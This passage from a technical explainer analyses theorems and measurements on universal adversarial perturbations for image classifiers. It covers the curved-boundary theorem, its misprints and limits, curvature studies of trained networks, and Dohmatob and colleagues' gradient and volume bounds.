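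6. **Choose the length.** For κ between 0 and 1, the factor 1 − 2κ lies between −1 and 1. Except with probability δ, the random term is then no lower than −Cρ/√m. It is enough to choose ρ so that κρ² = 1 + Cρ/√m, which leaves κ to spare. The positive solution is

   ρ = ½ [ C/(κ√m) + √( C²/(κ²m) + 4/κ ) ]

Since √(a² + b²) is at most a + b for positive a and b, this is at most C/(κ√m) + 1/√κ, the bound in the theorem.

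7. **Pick a vector.** A random v of this length fools at least a share 1 − δ − β of images on average, so at least one vector does so.

As in the flat case, a random vector from S typically does well, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues present the theorem as both an existence result and a method. The method is to find S and then draw a random vector from it.

Steps 5 and 6 also apply to −v, because the factor of 2 in the estimate is enough to bound large components of either sign, and v and −v span the same plane with r. So for a share 1 − δ − β of images on average, adding v and subtracting v both change the label. With a two-class linear classifier, they never both change the label of the same image.

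### A worked example

Take κ = 0.1, m = 50 and δ = 0.1. The disc in step 3 has a radius of 5, as in the earlier example, so a step exactly perpendicular to r(x) leaves it at 3. The theorem gives

ρ = √(2 log 20 / 50)/0.1 + 1/√0.1 ≈ 3.5 + 3.2 ≈ 6.6

If β is also 0.1, one vector at most 6.6 times as long as the distance to the boundary fools at least 80% of images. For the same m and δ, the flat-boundary theorem's bound is √(50e)/0.1 ≈ 117 times that distance, and the theorem guarantees only a universal direction.

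The gap between 3 and 6.6 allows for vectors that point partly away from the boundary, but most of it is unnecessary. Solving step 6 exactly gives 5.3. Step 5 is also loose, because it allows a 10% chance that s·r falls below −0.35, when the true chance in 50 dimensions is under 1%. With the exact probability, a length of 3.8 is enough even if r(x) lies entirely in S.

The bounds for other values, with δ = 0.1 throughout, are:

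| Dimension m | Curved, κ = 0.5 | Curved, κ = 0.1 | Curved, κ = 0.01 | Flat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.0 | 10.9 | 87 | 52 |
| 50 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 45 | 117 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 21 | 369 |

As the dimension grows, the bound for flat boundaries rises and the bound for curved boundaries falls. A random vector's component along the normal shrinks with the dimension, which slows its progress towards a flat boundary. Moving perpendicular to the normal is enough to reach a curved boundary, and a smaller normal component is better because it may point away from the boundary.

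However, a larger S is not always an advantage, because the boundary must curve by at least κ along most directions in S, which becomes harder to satisfy as m grows. The two theorems also use different subspaces, so m may differ between them for the same network.

The curved bound also depends much less on the share of images to be fooled. Lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.01 with m = 50 multiplies the flat bound by ten, to 1,166, but raises the curved bound for κ = 0.1 only from 6.6 to 7.8.

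Fairly gentle curvature would account for the perturbations the algorithm finds. CaffeNet's universal perturbation is about 39 times as long as the typical distance to the boundary. With m = 50 and δ = 0.1, the theorem gives a bound of 39 when κ is about 0.012, so the disc could have a radius of 43 times the typical distance to the boundary. Measurements are needed to determine whether the decision boundaries of trained networks curve this much along shared directions.

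### No condition on the normal vectors

The flat-boundary theorem requires most normal vectors to lie close to S. The curved-boundary theorem does not, and its conclusion is strongest when all the normal vectors are perpendicular to S. Then s·r = 0 for every s, so the random term disappears from step 4 and a length of √((1 − κ)/κ) is enough, which is 3 for κ = 0.1.

The two theorems can give very different bounds for a class whose region is a ball. Suppose the ball has a radius of 5 in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and the images in the class lie 4 from its centre, spread evenly in all directions. Their normals also point in all directions, so no low-dimensional subspace contains most of them. The flat-boundary theorem therefore applies only with m = d, and gives a bound of about 6,400 for δ = 0.1.

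The curved-boundary theorem applies here with S as the whole space, κ = 0.1 and β = 0, and it gives a bound of 3.2, close to the true answer. Nearly every vector slightly longer than 3 is almost perpendicular to nearly every image's normal, so adding it moves those images out of the ball.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that the second theorem does not generalise the first. As κ approaches zero, its bound goes to infinity instead of approaching the bound for flat boundaries. A linear classifier with ten classes meets the first theorem's conditions with m = 9 but cannot meet the second's.

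### The inequality sign and the missing factor of ½

In the quadratic model, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues print ≤ 0 where the version above has ≥ 0. Their proof uses ≥ 0, and only this sign makes sense. With H = 0, the printed condition would mean that the label changes whenever r·v ≤ ‖r‖₂², even when v = 0 and the input is unchanged. Defining F the other way round wouldn't fix this, because it would also reverse the sign of the term with α.

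The mismatch in the 2017 preprint also appears in a chapter of Moosavi Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, with the same ≤ in the model and ≥ in the proof. That chapter is based partly on the ICLR version, *Robustness of Classifiers to Universal Perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018). The mismatch is a misprint and does not affect the argument.

The missing factor of ½ changes the numbers. A second-order expansion of F around z is

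F(x + v) ≈ α r·(v − r) + ½ (v − r)ᵀH(v − r)

but the model leaves out the ½ and so counts the bending twice. The caption to the paper's drawing of the curvature assumption gives the disc's radius as 1/κ. That is the right radius for the full expansion, but the model used in the proof gives 1/(2κ).

For example, the ball's boundary is the zero set of F(y) = ‖y − c‖₂² − 25, where c is the centre. At the boundary, the gradient has length 10 and H is twice the identity matrix, so uᵀHu/α = 0.2‖u‖₂², which gives the correct curvature, 1/5. But with κ = 0.2, the theorem's formula gives a length of only 2.3, and a vector that short moves almost none of the images out of the ball.

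The theorem isn't false, because the quadratic model is one of its assumptions, and the ball violates the model if H is its true Hessian. But anyone who measures H on a network and puts the result into the formula will get a norm that is too small. The remedy is to replace κ with κ/2:

ρ = 2√(2 log(2/δ) / m) / κ + √(2/κ)

For a measured curvature of κ = 0.1, the disc has a radius of 10, a perpendicular step leaves the disc after a distance of 4.4, and the bound is 11.4 instead of 6.6. The correction at most doubles the bound, so it doesn't change the comparison with 117.

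Stating the result in terms of the disc's radius R avoids the problem. If the region around the image lies inside a disc of radius R in most of the planes, the bound is

ρ = 2R √(2 log(2/δ) / m) + √(2R)

With R = 5 this is again 6.6.

### How large κ can be

The theorem is stated for any κ > 0, but its assumptions contradict each other if κ is too large. It therefore doesn't imply that universal perturbations can be arbitrarily short if the boundary curves enough.

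Setting v = 0 gives a first bound on κ. A zero perturbation can't change the label, so the left-hand side of the model must be negative there, which means rᵀHr/α < 1. The curvature assumption applies to every u in the plane, including u = r, so κ ≤ rᵀHr/α < 1. Step 6 of the proof also depends on this bound, because it replaces 1 − 2κ with 1, which is valid only for κ between 0 and 1.

The definition of r(x) gives a tighter limit on κ. No perturbation shorter than 1 changes the label, so the disc of radius 1/(2κ) must contain every point in the plane within distance 1 of x. Its radius must therefore be at least 1, so κ is at most ½. At κ = ½, the disc is centred on x and the boundary is equally close in every direction in the plane. The theorem's bound then approaches √2 as m grows, and it can't go lower.

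### Curvature along r(x) itself

The curvature of a boundary depends only on directions tangent to it, but the theorem's condition covers every u in the plane, and one of those directions is r(x). Let t be the tangent direction in the plane. The condition concerns three numbers:

a = rᵀHr/α, b = rᵀHt/α, c = tᵀHt/α

Only c is the curvature of the slice at z. The condition holds if a and c are both at least κ and (a − κ)(c − κ) ≥ b². A boundary can therefore curve strongly towards the image and still fail the condition because a is too small or b is too large.

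If a = b = 0 and c = 0.1, the model's boundary is a parabola that opens away from z on the image's side. The theorem doesn't apply, since a is less than any positive κ. But a perpendicular step crosses the parabola at 1/√0.1 ≈ 3.2, only slightly farther out than where it would leave the disc. The parabola and the disc differ mainly behind the image. A step directly away from z leaves the disc at 9 and never crosses the parabola, but a random vector in many dimensions almost never points that way. The requirement on a makes the proof simple, and a weaker condition would probably be enough.

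The numbers a and b also depend on how the scores behave away from the boundary. In the previous section's example, the score gap is (w·x + b₀)(1 + ‖x‖₂²), where b₀ is a constant. Its boundary is a hyperplane, so c = 0 in every plane, but wᵀHw at z is 4‖w‖₂²(w·z) = −4b₀‖w‖₂², which is nonzero unless b₀ = 0. Multiplying a score gap by a positive function can change a and b without changing any label, so two classifiers that always give the same labels may differ in whether they meet the condition.

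### What the Hessian at one point can't show

The theorem requires the quadratic model to hold out to the distance ρ, which is several times the distance to the boundary. Curvature at z describes the boundary only near z, and the boundary may straighten out or turn away before a sideways step reaches it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is more global than the usual notion of curvature, because the slice has to stay inside the disc throughout that larger neighbourhood.

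Many networks don't have a useful Hessian at z. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that ReLU networks, which use the function max(0, t) between layers, can compute only piecewise linear functions. The Hessian of such a function is zero wherever it exists. The boundary consists of flat facets, like a polyhedron with very many faces, and bends only at the creases where the facets meet.

The theorem's second assumption, read literally, fails for these networks. The proof still works if we instead assume directly that the region lies inside the disc, and this has to hold only for points at distance ρ from the image, because the proof uses no others. A polygon with many short sides can satisfy this condition even though each side is flat.

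### Images on both sides of a boundary

A boundary that bends towards the images on one side bends away from those on the other, so the sign of its curvature depends on which side an image is on. Suppose everything outside the ball in the earlier example belongs to a second class. The ball's surface curves away from those outside images, so a perpendicular step never takes them across it, as the table above shows. A vector that moves nearly all the inside images out of the ball will therefore move hardly any outside images in. If half the images are outside, the fooling rate is about 50%, the same limit as for a balanced two-class linear classifier.

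To meet the theorem's condition for almost all images, a classifier therefore needs a more complicated boundary. The nearest part of the boundary must bend around the images of each class, and it must curve along the same directions in S for different classes. A wavy boundary between two classes could do this, with the images of one class under the crests and those of the other above the troughs. A sideways step of half a wavelength would then carry images of both classes across the boundary.

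### Sufficient but not necessary

A universal perturbation doesn't require positive curvature. The ten-class linear classifier in the previous section has flat boundaries and a κ of zero, but one long enough vector fools it on 90% of images.

Curvature by itself also doesn't make a classifier easy to fool. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that how easily a perturbation changes an image's label depends on the image's distance to the boundary, not on the boundary's shape. The theorem compares shapes at a fixed distance of 1. If the distance is D and the disc has radius R, both in pixel-value units, a perpendicular step leaves the disc at a length of √(2RD − D²). With R = 500, this is 99 for D = 10 and 300 for D = 100. A classifier that keeps its boundaries further from the images can therefore need longer universal perturbations even if its boundaries curve just as much.

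## Whether trained networks meet the curvature condition

The curved-boundary theorem applies to a trained network only if its decision boundaries bend towards most images along most directions of one shared subspace. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for such a subspace for LeNet, a small convolutional network they trained on CIFAR-10. Random vectors from the subspace they found make strong universal perturbations, but the curvature measurements do not fully establish the theorem's condition.

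### Building the curved subspace

The researchers built the curved subspace, S_c, from 100 training images:

1. For each image xᵢ, find the nearest boundary point, zᵢ = xᵢ + r(xᵢ).
2. Compute Hᵢ, the Hessian at zᵢ of the gap between the two tied scores, and project it onto the boundary's tangent plane to get PᵢHᵢPᵢ.
3. Average the projected Hessians: H̄ = (1/100) Σ PᵢHᵢPᵢ.
4. Keep the m eigenvectors of H̄ with the largest eigenvalues. Their span is S_c.

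Averaging picks out the bending that images share. If the boundary bends towards half the images along some direction and equally sharply away from the other half, the bends cancel. If it bends along a direction near only one of the hundred images, averaging shrinks that bend to a hundredth of its size. A direction therefore has a large eigenvalue only if the boundary along that direction bends towards many of the images, or extremely sharply towards a few.

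A full Hessian has about 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image and 22.7 billion for a 224 × 224 ImageNet image. Fortunately, standard methods for finding eigenvectors need only the product of the matrix with a vector, which two gradients can approximate:

Hv ≈ [∇F(z + hv) − ∇F(z − hv)] / (2h)

Here F is the score gap and h is a small step. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, which reused Moosavi-Dezfooli's research code, describes a calculation of this kind that never stores the average Hessian.

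To test whether the directions carry over to new images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took boundary points near 1,000 validation images. At each point, they averaged

(Pv)ᵀH(Pv) / ‖Pv‖₂²

over random vectors v from S_c. The average was clearly positive when m was small, so the boundary tends to bend towards unseen images along these directions too.

### Random vectors from the curved subspace

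The theorem predicts that most random vectors from a suitable subspace are universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed S_c from 100 images, drew random vectors from it, and scaled them to a fifth of the norm that random noise needs to fool LeNet on most images. When m was small, these vectors fooled the network on nearly 85% of validation images. The original algorithm needed at least 2,000 training images to reach a similar rate. Comparing the image counts overstates the saving, because each of the 100 images supplies the curvature in all 3,071 tangent directions, whereas a step of the original algorithm supplies a single vector.

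Random vectors from the normal subspace, S_f, fooled fewer images than vectors of the same norm from S_c. This is the best evidence in the paper that curvature matters. S_f captures more of the sampled normals than any other subspace of the same dimension, so if the boundaries were flat, it should supply roughly the best random vectors.

The fooling rate also suggests that the boundaries are curved. If each image's nearest boundary were flat and no other were within reach, v and −v could never both fool the same image, so random draws of v would fool at most 50% of images on average. A rate of 85% requires curved boundaries, or boundaries with other classes close enough for −v to cross.

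*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* helps to separate these two explanations. In several small networks, moving an image either way along the most positively curved directions raised the score of the same class. If the scores were linear, a direction that raised a class's score when added would lower it when subtracted. The effect was roughly symmetric for networks trained on natural images, but not always for those trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

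### Slices through the boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also plotted slices of the boundary in the plane spanned by r(x) and a second vector v, for LeNet and for CaffeNet, the ImageNet network. The boundary curved strongly towards the image when v was a universal perturbation from the original algorithm, but looked nearly flat when v was random. The algorithm has no step that measures or favours curvature, so it found these directions by trying to fool many images at once.

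In the plotted slices, the boundary curves to meet the universal perturbation. This weakens the alternative explanation that the perturbation crosses a flat boundary because it is so long. CaffeNet's perturbation is about 39 times as long as the typical distance to the boundary, so it could cross a flat one if it tilted towards it by as little as 1.5°. But the plots cover only a few images and don't measure the curvature.

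### Diversity and transfer

If universal perturbations are essentially random vectors from one subspace, there should be many different ones. The perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew from S_c for CIFAR-10 had pairwise normalised inner products below 0.1.

The same idea could explain why the five GoogLeNet perturbations from reshuffled samples have inner products of up to 0.1, which is much too large for random vectors in the whole image space. Random unit vectors from a subspace of a few hundred dimensions would be about this similar. In 300 dimensions, their typical inner product is about 0.06, and the largest among ten pairs would be around 0.1.

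Universal perturbations would transfer between networks whose curved subspaces were similar. The researchers used principal angles to compare the S_c of LeNet with that of NiN (Network in Network), another small CIFAR-10 network. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen in their own subspaces. For two random 50-dimensional subspaces of the CIFAR-10 image space, even the first angle is about 75°. The first few angles between the LeNet and NiN subspaces were very small, so the two networks share some curved directions almost exactly.

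For ImageNet, the researchers took one direction from CaffeNet's S_c and plotted slices of VGG-16's boundary along it. The boundary bent towards the image in most of the slices. Yet in the 2016 transfer tests, CaffeNet's universal perturbation fooled VGG-16 less than half as often as it fooled CaffeNet. Evidently, a perturbation can fail even where the boundary bends towards the image, if the bend is too gentle for the perturbation's length.

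### From a positive average to the theorem's condition

The theorem requires the curvature to exceed some κ along most directions of the subspace S_c, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average over directions, which can be positive even when the curvature is negative along most of them. Suppose that S_c has 50 dimensions and that the boundary near some image has curvature 0.4 along one of them and −0.006 along each of the other 49. The average is about 0.002, but the curvature is negative along about 60% of random directions.

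The size of their average is also hard to interpret, because they did not divide it by the length of the gradient. Doubling all of a network's scores doubles the Hessian but leaves the boundary where it was. The sign of the average is meaningful, but we can't infer the radius of the bend from it. The measurement also covers only tangent directions, whereas the theorem's condition includes r(x) itself.

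Moosavi-Dezfooli and his colleagues reported neither κ nor β for any trained network, so the theorem's bound cannot be checked against their LeNet result. A rough calculation shows what values the theorem would need. If random noise must be √3,072 ≈ 55 times as long as the distance to the boundary, a perturbation a fifth as long is 11 times that distance. For the theorem to guarantee a fooling rate of 85% at this length, with m = 50, δ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the region around the image would have to fit inside a disc of radius about 10 times the distance to the boundary in at least 95% of the slices. The published slices look curved enough to make this plausible, but it has not been tested.

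### Mostly flat, and otherwise leaning negative

In a companion study, *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) computed all the principal curvatures of the decision boundaries of LeNet and NiN at points near 1,000 validation images. Most were close to zero. The rest were both positive and negative but skewed negative, and where the curvature is negative, the boundary bends away from the image. They found the same skew in networks trained on ImageNet.

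The average of all the principal curvatures is slightly negative, but S_c can still be positively curved because the theorem places no condition on the directions outside it. Step 4 of the construction picks the most positively curved directions for S_c. The average curvature over S_c must therefore fall as m grows, reaching the slightly negative value when m equals the number of dimensions of the image space and S_c becomes the whole space. This fits the finding that the average is clearly positive only in small subspaces.

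In the preprint of the companion study, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017), a table lists the average curvature near natural images as positive for 97% of LeNet's boundary points and 94% of NiN's, but the text calls it negative. The table's signs are probably reversed, because the study's method for detecting adversarial images also classifies images with a negative average as unperturbed.

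In the companion study, Fawzi and colleagues separately tested whether images share curved directions. They collected the most curved principal directions near 100 training images and extracted the leading singular vectors from them. Near 1,000 unseen images, LeNet's boundary bent much more along the first of these vectors than along random directions. But they compared absolute values, so a bend away from the image counted as much as a bend towards it. The results support the claim that images share curved directions, but they don't show which way the boundary bends along them.

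### Curvature in a network made of flat pieces

An obvious objection to all these measurements is that a ReLU network's boundary is made of flat facets. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* concedes that the exact curvature is either zero or undefined everywhere, but argues that the finite differences used in the calculation correspond to a smooth approximation of the boundary.

A one-dimensional example shows when this answer works. Suppose the slope of F rises from −1 to +1 over a distance of 10, in 100 equal jumps of 0.02. The exact second derivative is zero between jumps and undefined at them. A finite difference with h = 1 spans about 20 jumps, which change the slope by a total of 0.4. Dividing by 2h gives 0.2, the correct average rate of bending. With h = 0.01, the calculation usually gives 0 and occasionally 1. The step therefore has to be longer than the typical gap between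 creases. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues similarly note that smooth functions approximate ReLU networks well at scales coarser than the flat pieces.

Creases much smaller than the perturbation's length don't matter for the theorem either. But a finite difference with a short step describes the boundary only near z, as an exact Hessian does.

### Curvature or closeness

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that curvature "is the governing factor" in robustness to universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli was more cautious in the 2020 review with Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues. Besides their point that distance matters rather than shape, they wrote only that in neural networks there "seems" to be a correlation between curved directions and directions vulnerable to attack.

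The weaker claim is safer, because the curved directions also contain much of the normal vectors. Fawzi and colleagues took the span of the first 200 shared curved directions and projected several kinds of vector onto it. The table gives the share of each vector's length that remained:

| Vector | LeNet | NiN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal perturbation, from DeepFool | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
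| Spatial gradient of the image | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

In the last row, differences between images project onto the subspace less than random noise does. This rules out one trivial explanation, that the subspace contains the directions in which photographs vary most.

The first row means that noise from this subspace would be more effective even if every boundary were flat. For LeNet, a random unit vector from the subspace has a component of about 0.64/√200 ≈ 0.045 along a typical normal, 2.5 times as large as for a random unit vector from the whole space. Fawzi and colleagues found that LeNet was far more sensitive to noise inside the subspace than to noise perpendicular to it, but flat boundaries would produce some of that difference.

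By this estimate, if the boundaries were flat, vectors from the subspace could be 40% as long as ordinary noise. The vectors that fooled LeNet on 85% of images were 20% as long. Curvature could explain the remaining factor of two, but so could a smaller subspace with more concentrated normals, since the researchers built the two subspaces differently and the 85% result comes from small values of m. The poorer performance of S_f is evidence for curvature, but an experiment that changed the curvature and kept every distance fixed would be more convincing.

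*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* also found it difficult to separate the two. The singular vectors of many DeepFool perturbations contain no curvature information, but they ranked directions by their importance to the network much as the curvature calculation did. The paper used these simpler vectors for its ImageNet networks, so its ImageNet results do not measure curvature.

### Newer and larger networks

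Nobody appears to have measured shared positive curvature on a modern network, whether a vision transformer, a CLIP encoder or a large convolutional network. The closest recent work, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026), studies two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, both trained on CIFAR-10. To get an exact Hessian for the curvature measurements, the researchers replaced ReLU with ELU, a smooth function. This had little effect on accuracy.

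For each image, Paiton and colleagues searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on, up to 50 directions. With pixel values from 0 to 1, moving images a distance of 0.25 along their first direction cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network from 95.3% to 1.9%. Moving them the same distance along their tenth direction cut it to 10.5%. A single flat boundary could not produce this, because if the first direction pointed straight at the boundary, the other nine would run parallel to it and never cross it. Either the boundary bends or several classes have boundaries close to the image, and the researchers found more than one other class near typical images.

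The researchers found both positive and negative principal curvatures at every boundary point they examined. Curvature was larger in the subspaces found by their search than in random ones. In ordinarily trained networks, however, the mean curvature in those subspaces tended to be negative, so the boundary is close in many directions along which it does not, on average, bend towards the image. This fits poorly with an account based on positive curvature, but it doesn't refute the theorem's account of universal perturbations, because each subspace is specific to one image and the researchers did not look for directions that images share.

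Paiton and colleagues also dispute the formula behind the earlier measurements. Moosavi-Dezfooli's thesis and the companion study give the projection onto the tangent plane as P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, which is a projection only if the gradient has length 1. On a sphere of radius 10 in ten dimensions, where every principal curvature is 0.1, the printed formula was off by about 150,000 on average. If the original code normalised the gradient first, the error is only a misprint. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier results may be correct for the cases studied.

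Projecting the Hessian can give the boundary's curvature, contrary to their broader objection. They also tested a version with a normalised gradient and reported an average error of 1.0 for a sphere of radius 0.1 in ten dimensions, whose nine principal curvatures are all 10. A proper projection gives those nine values correctly, plus a zero for the direction perpendicular to the surface. Counting that zero as a tenth curvature produces an average error of exactly 1.0. Averaging such projected Hessians over many images, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did for LeNet, would therefore be a valid way to look for a shared curved subspace in the newer networks.

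## Sufficient conditions based on gradients and volume

Both of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' theorems depend on the minimal perturbation r(x). Dohmatob and colleagues criticized this in 2022, arguing that conditions stated in terms of r(x) are hard to verify. They also objected that the earlier work guarantees universal perturbations only inside a subspace that aligns with the classifier's gradients across all the data.

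The first criticism applies to both theorems, because the flat-boundary theorem projects r(x) onto the subspace and the curved-boundary theorem measures curvature at x + r(x), in planes that contain r(x). The second applies only to the flat-boundary theorem. The curved-boundary theorem requires a subspace of shared curvature but, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues stress, puts no condition on the normal vectors.

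Dohmatob and colleagues replace the boundary's normal vector at x + r(x) with the classifier's gradient at x, which is quick to compute. They still require these gradients to align with a subspace, but allow exceptions for a fraction of the images.

### Viable subspaces

Take a classifier with two classes and a score f(x) that is positive for one class and negative or zero for the other. The attacker wants to push images of the positive class across to the other side. Let n(x) = ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖₂ be the unit vector along the gradient, and let P_V be the projection onto a subspace V. In the definition of Dohmatob and colleagues, V is (α, δ)-viable if

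P( ‖P_V n(x)‖₂ ≥ α ) ≥ 1 − δ

where x is a random image of the positive class. For all but a share δ of these images, V therefore contains at least a fraction α of the gradient's length. If V were perpendicular to the gradient at x, small steps within V would barely change the score.

A random subspace is viable with a small α. If the subspace has m of the d dimensions, α can be √(m/d) − t for any t between 0 and √(m/d), with δ = 2exp(−t²d/2). For example, a random subspace with one hundredth of the dimensions of an ImageNet image has α = 0.09 and δ ≈ 0.001 when t = 0.01.

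The leading eigenvectors of the matrix E[n(x)n(x)ᵀ] usually give a better subspace. This is the second-moment matrix of the gradient directions, a counterpart of the matrix of boundary normals used for the flat case. Its eigenvalues add up to 1. Let s be the sum of the m largest, and let V be the span of their eigenvectors. Then, for any α below √s, V is viable with

δ = (1 − s) / (1 − α²)

The formula follows because the squared length of P_V n(x) averages s and never exceeds 1. If it is below α² for a share δ of images, the average is at most δα² + (1 − δ), and solving for δ gives the formula. With s = 0.9, at least 87% of images have at least half of their gradient's length in V. With s = 0.5, the formula guarantees this for only a third of them.

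Dohmatob and colleagues call the matrix a covariance, and in their main experiments they subtract the mean gradient direction before computing it. Their proof does not subtract the mean, and the difference can matter. For example, the gradients of a linear classifier all point the same way, so subtracting the mean leaves a matrix of zeros and loses the one direction that works on every image.

### The margin bound

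The margin of an image is its score divided by the length of the gradient:

M(x) = f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂

This is the exact distance to the boundary for a linear classifier, and the length of DeepFool's first step for any other classifier. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change it.

Dohmatob and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the gradient changes gradually, so that for some constant L

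‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖₂ for all x and x′

It also assumes that the gradient has length at least G on all but a share γ of images. If V is (α, δ)-viable and the norm budget ξ is at most αG/L, then

fooling rate of V ≥ P( M(x) ≤ αξ/2 ) − δ − γ

If V is itself random, the bound applies to its average fooling rate.

To see why, take an image that meets both conditions and let p be the length of its gradient's projection onto V, so p ≥ α‖∇f(x)‖₂. Move a distance ξ within V in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If the gradient stayed constant, the score would fall by pξ. Changes in the gradient can reduce this fall by at most Lξ²/2. Since ξ ≤ αG/L ≤ p/L, the reduction is at most pξ/2, so the score still falls by at least pξ/2. That is enough to change the label if f(x) ≤ pξ/2, which holds whenever M(x) ≤ αξ/2.

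For a random subspace with a hundredth of the dimensions, an image with a margin of 50 then needs a budget of about 1,100, if the classifier is smooth enough. The factor of ½ accounts for half of this. A linear classifier needs only about 500, since the √(d/m) rule for random subspaces gives ten times the margin. *How Many Dimensions Are Required to Find an Adversarial Example?* (Godfrey et al., 2023) generalises this rule to other norms. The success of an attack confined to V depends on the budget times (m/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1 for a budget in the ℓp norm. Restricting an attack to a hundredth of the dimensions therefore multiplies the required budget by 10 in the ℓ2 norm and by 100 in the ℓ∞ norm.

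The limit on ξ is necessary. If the negative class fills a ball and the positive images lie outside it, a step within V may miss the ball no matter how long the step is.

### A matching upper bound, and what gradients miss

For convex functions, the bound is nearly tight. Suppose f is convex and V contains at most a fraction α of the gradient's length at every positive image. A convex function never drops below its tangent plane, so a step of length ξ within V lowers the score by at most α‖∇f(x)‖₂ξ. It follows that

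fooling rate of V ≤ P( M(x) ≤ αξ )

Apart from the deductions δ and γ, the upper and lower bounds differ only by a factor of two in the budget.

Convexity of f means the negative region is convex, so the boundary is flat or bends away from the positive images. The upper bound therefore doesn't apply to images inside a ball, whose boundary bends towards them. If V were perpendicular to all their gradients, α would be zero and the margin theorem would guarantee nothing, but the curved-boundary theorem would give its shortest perturbations, because a sideways step leaves the ball. The margin theorem treats all bending as a possible loss, so positive curvature doesn't improve its guarantee.

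### How far the conditions can be checked

M(x), α and δ are easy to estimate from a network's scores and gradients on held-out images. Dohmatob and colleagues say this of their bounds as a whole, but the bounds also depend on L, which is not easy to estimate because it has to hold everywhere. In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps at the boundaries between linear regions, so no finite L exists.

They therefore prove a second version that allows the gradient to change abruptly, but by no more than a fixed amount within some radius of the image. They show that wide ReLU networks with random weights satisfy this condition, as do two-layer networks whose weights barely change during training. They do not prove this for fully trained networks, and both versions cover only two classes.

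Their experiments used small two-layer networks on simulated data, LeNet on the handwritten digits 0 and 8, and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The measured fooling rates stayed above the predicted lower bounds. But for the random-subspace tests, they computed the predictions as if the gradient never changed, because this assumption worked in practice. The agreement therefore supports the linear formula for these networks but does not test the smoothness conditions.

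### One vector for each image

The fooling rate in these theorems counts an image as fooled if any vector in V within the budget changes its label. Each image may use a different vector, whereas the fooling rate for universal perturbations applies the same vector to every image. If V is the whole space, the theorems' rate is the ordinary success rate of image-specific attacks. A high rate for a 100-dimensional V shows that V contains image-specific perturbations, but not that it contains a single perturbation that works across images.

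V is relevant to universal perturbations only when it is one-dimensional. If V is the line through a unit vector u, each image is perturbed by su for some s between −ξ and ξ. This is close to a universal direction, except that the sign and size of the perturbation can differ between images.

We can reduce a larger viable subspace to a line by drawing u at random from V, as in the proof of the flat-boundary theorem. The component of u along n(x) is then typically about α/√m, so an image with a margin of 1 needs a budget of roughly 2√m/α. The flat-boundary theorem has the same √m factor.

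It also makes the smoothness condition much stricter. With α/√m in place of α, the permitted budget is large enough only if G/L is at least 2m/α² times the margin. The ratio G/L is roughly the smallest radius of curvature the boundary may have in any direction. For m = 50 and α = 1, that radius must be at least 100 times the margin. The curved-boundary theorem could account for CaffeNet's perturbations with a radius of curvature 43 times the distance to the boundary, which is too small for the margin theorem. For universal perturbations, the main advantage of using gradients is therefore that they are easier to measure.

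### Class regions with a finite volume

Another result in the 2022 preprint by Dohmatob and colleagues assumes that the region of one class is compact, meaning closed and bounded, and that the images of that class are spread uniformly over it. Under these assumptions, almost any direction in a high-dimensional space gives a universal perturbation for that class. The result requires no conditions on gradients or curvature.

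Suppose the images with a given label form a ball of radius R. Adding v to an image x in the ball leaves its label unchanged only if x + v is also in the ball. The images that keep their label are those in the overlap between the ball and a copy of it shifted by −v. If v has length ξ, the centres of the two balls are ξ apart.

Let y be a point in the overlap and c the point midway between the centres. The squared distances from y to the two centres are each at most R², and their average equals ‖y − c‖₂² + ξ²/4. So y lies within √(R² − ξ²/4) of c, and the whole overlap fits inside a ball of that radius. Volume in d dimensions grows as the dth power of the radius, so the share of images that stay is at most

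(1 − ξ²/(4R²))^(d/2) ≤ exp(−dξ²/(8R²))

The fooling rate on this class is therefore at least 1 − exp(−dξ²/(8R²)), whatever the direction of v. For d = 150,528, a vector whose length is 0.93% of the radius moves at least 80% of the images out of the ball.

For a compact region of any other shape, let R be the radius of the ball with the same volume. By the Riesz–Sobolev rearrangement inequality, the ball overlaps its randomly shifted copies at least as much, on average, as the region overlaps its own. Random vectors therefore move at least as many images out of the region, on average, as out of the ball. Dohmatob and colleagues' general bound replaces R with 2R, which gives a fooling rate of at least 1 − exp(−dξ²/(32R²)) for some direction. When this rate is close to 100%, most directions must do nearly as well, because the proof averages over random directions.

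### Testing the volume result on photographs

Existing measurements can test the theorem's prediction about random noise. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of 4% of the norm of an average image. The radius R of a class region is unknown, but it can't be much larger than that norm, because among regions of a given volume, a ball centred on the origin has its points closest to the origin, and even there almost all of them lie at a distance of nearly R.

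With ξ/R = 0.04 and d = 150,528, the exponent in the general bound is 7.5, which gives a predicted fooling rate above 99.9%. For a ball, the exponent is 30. But random noise of this size fooled CaffeNet on only 10% of images.

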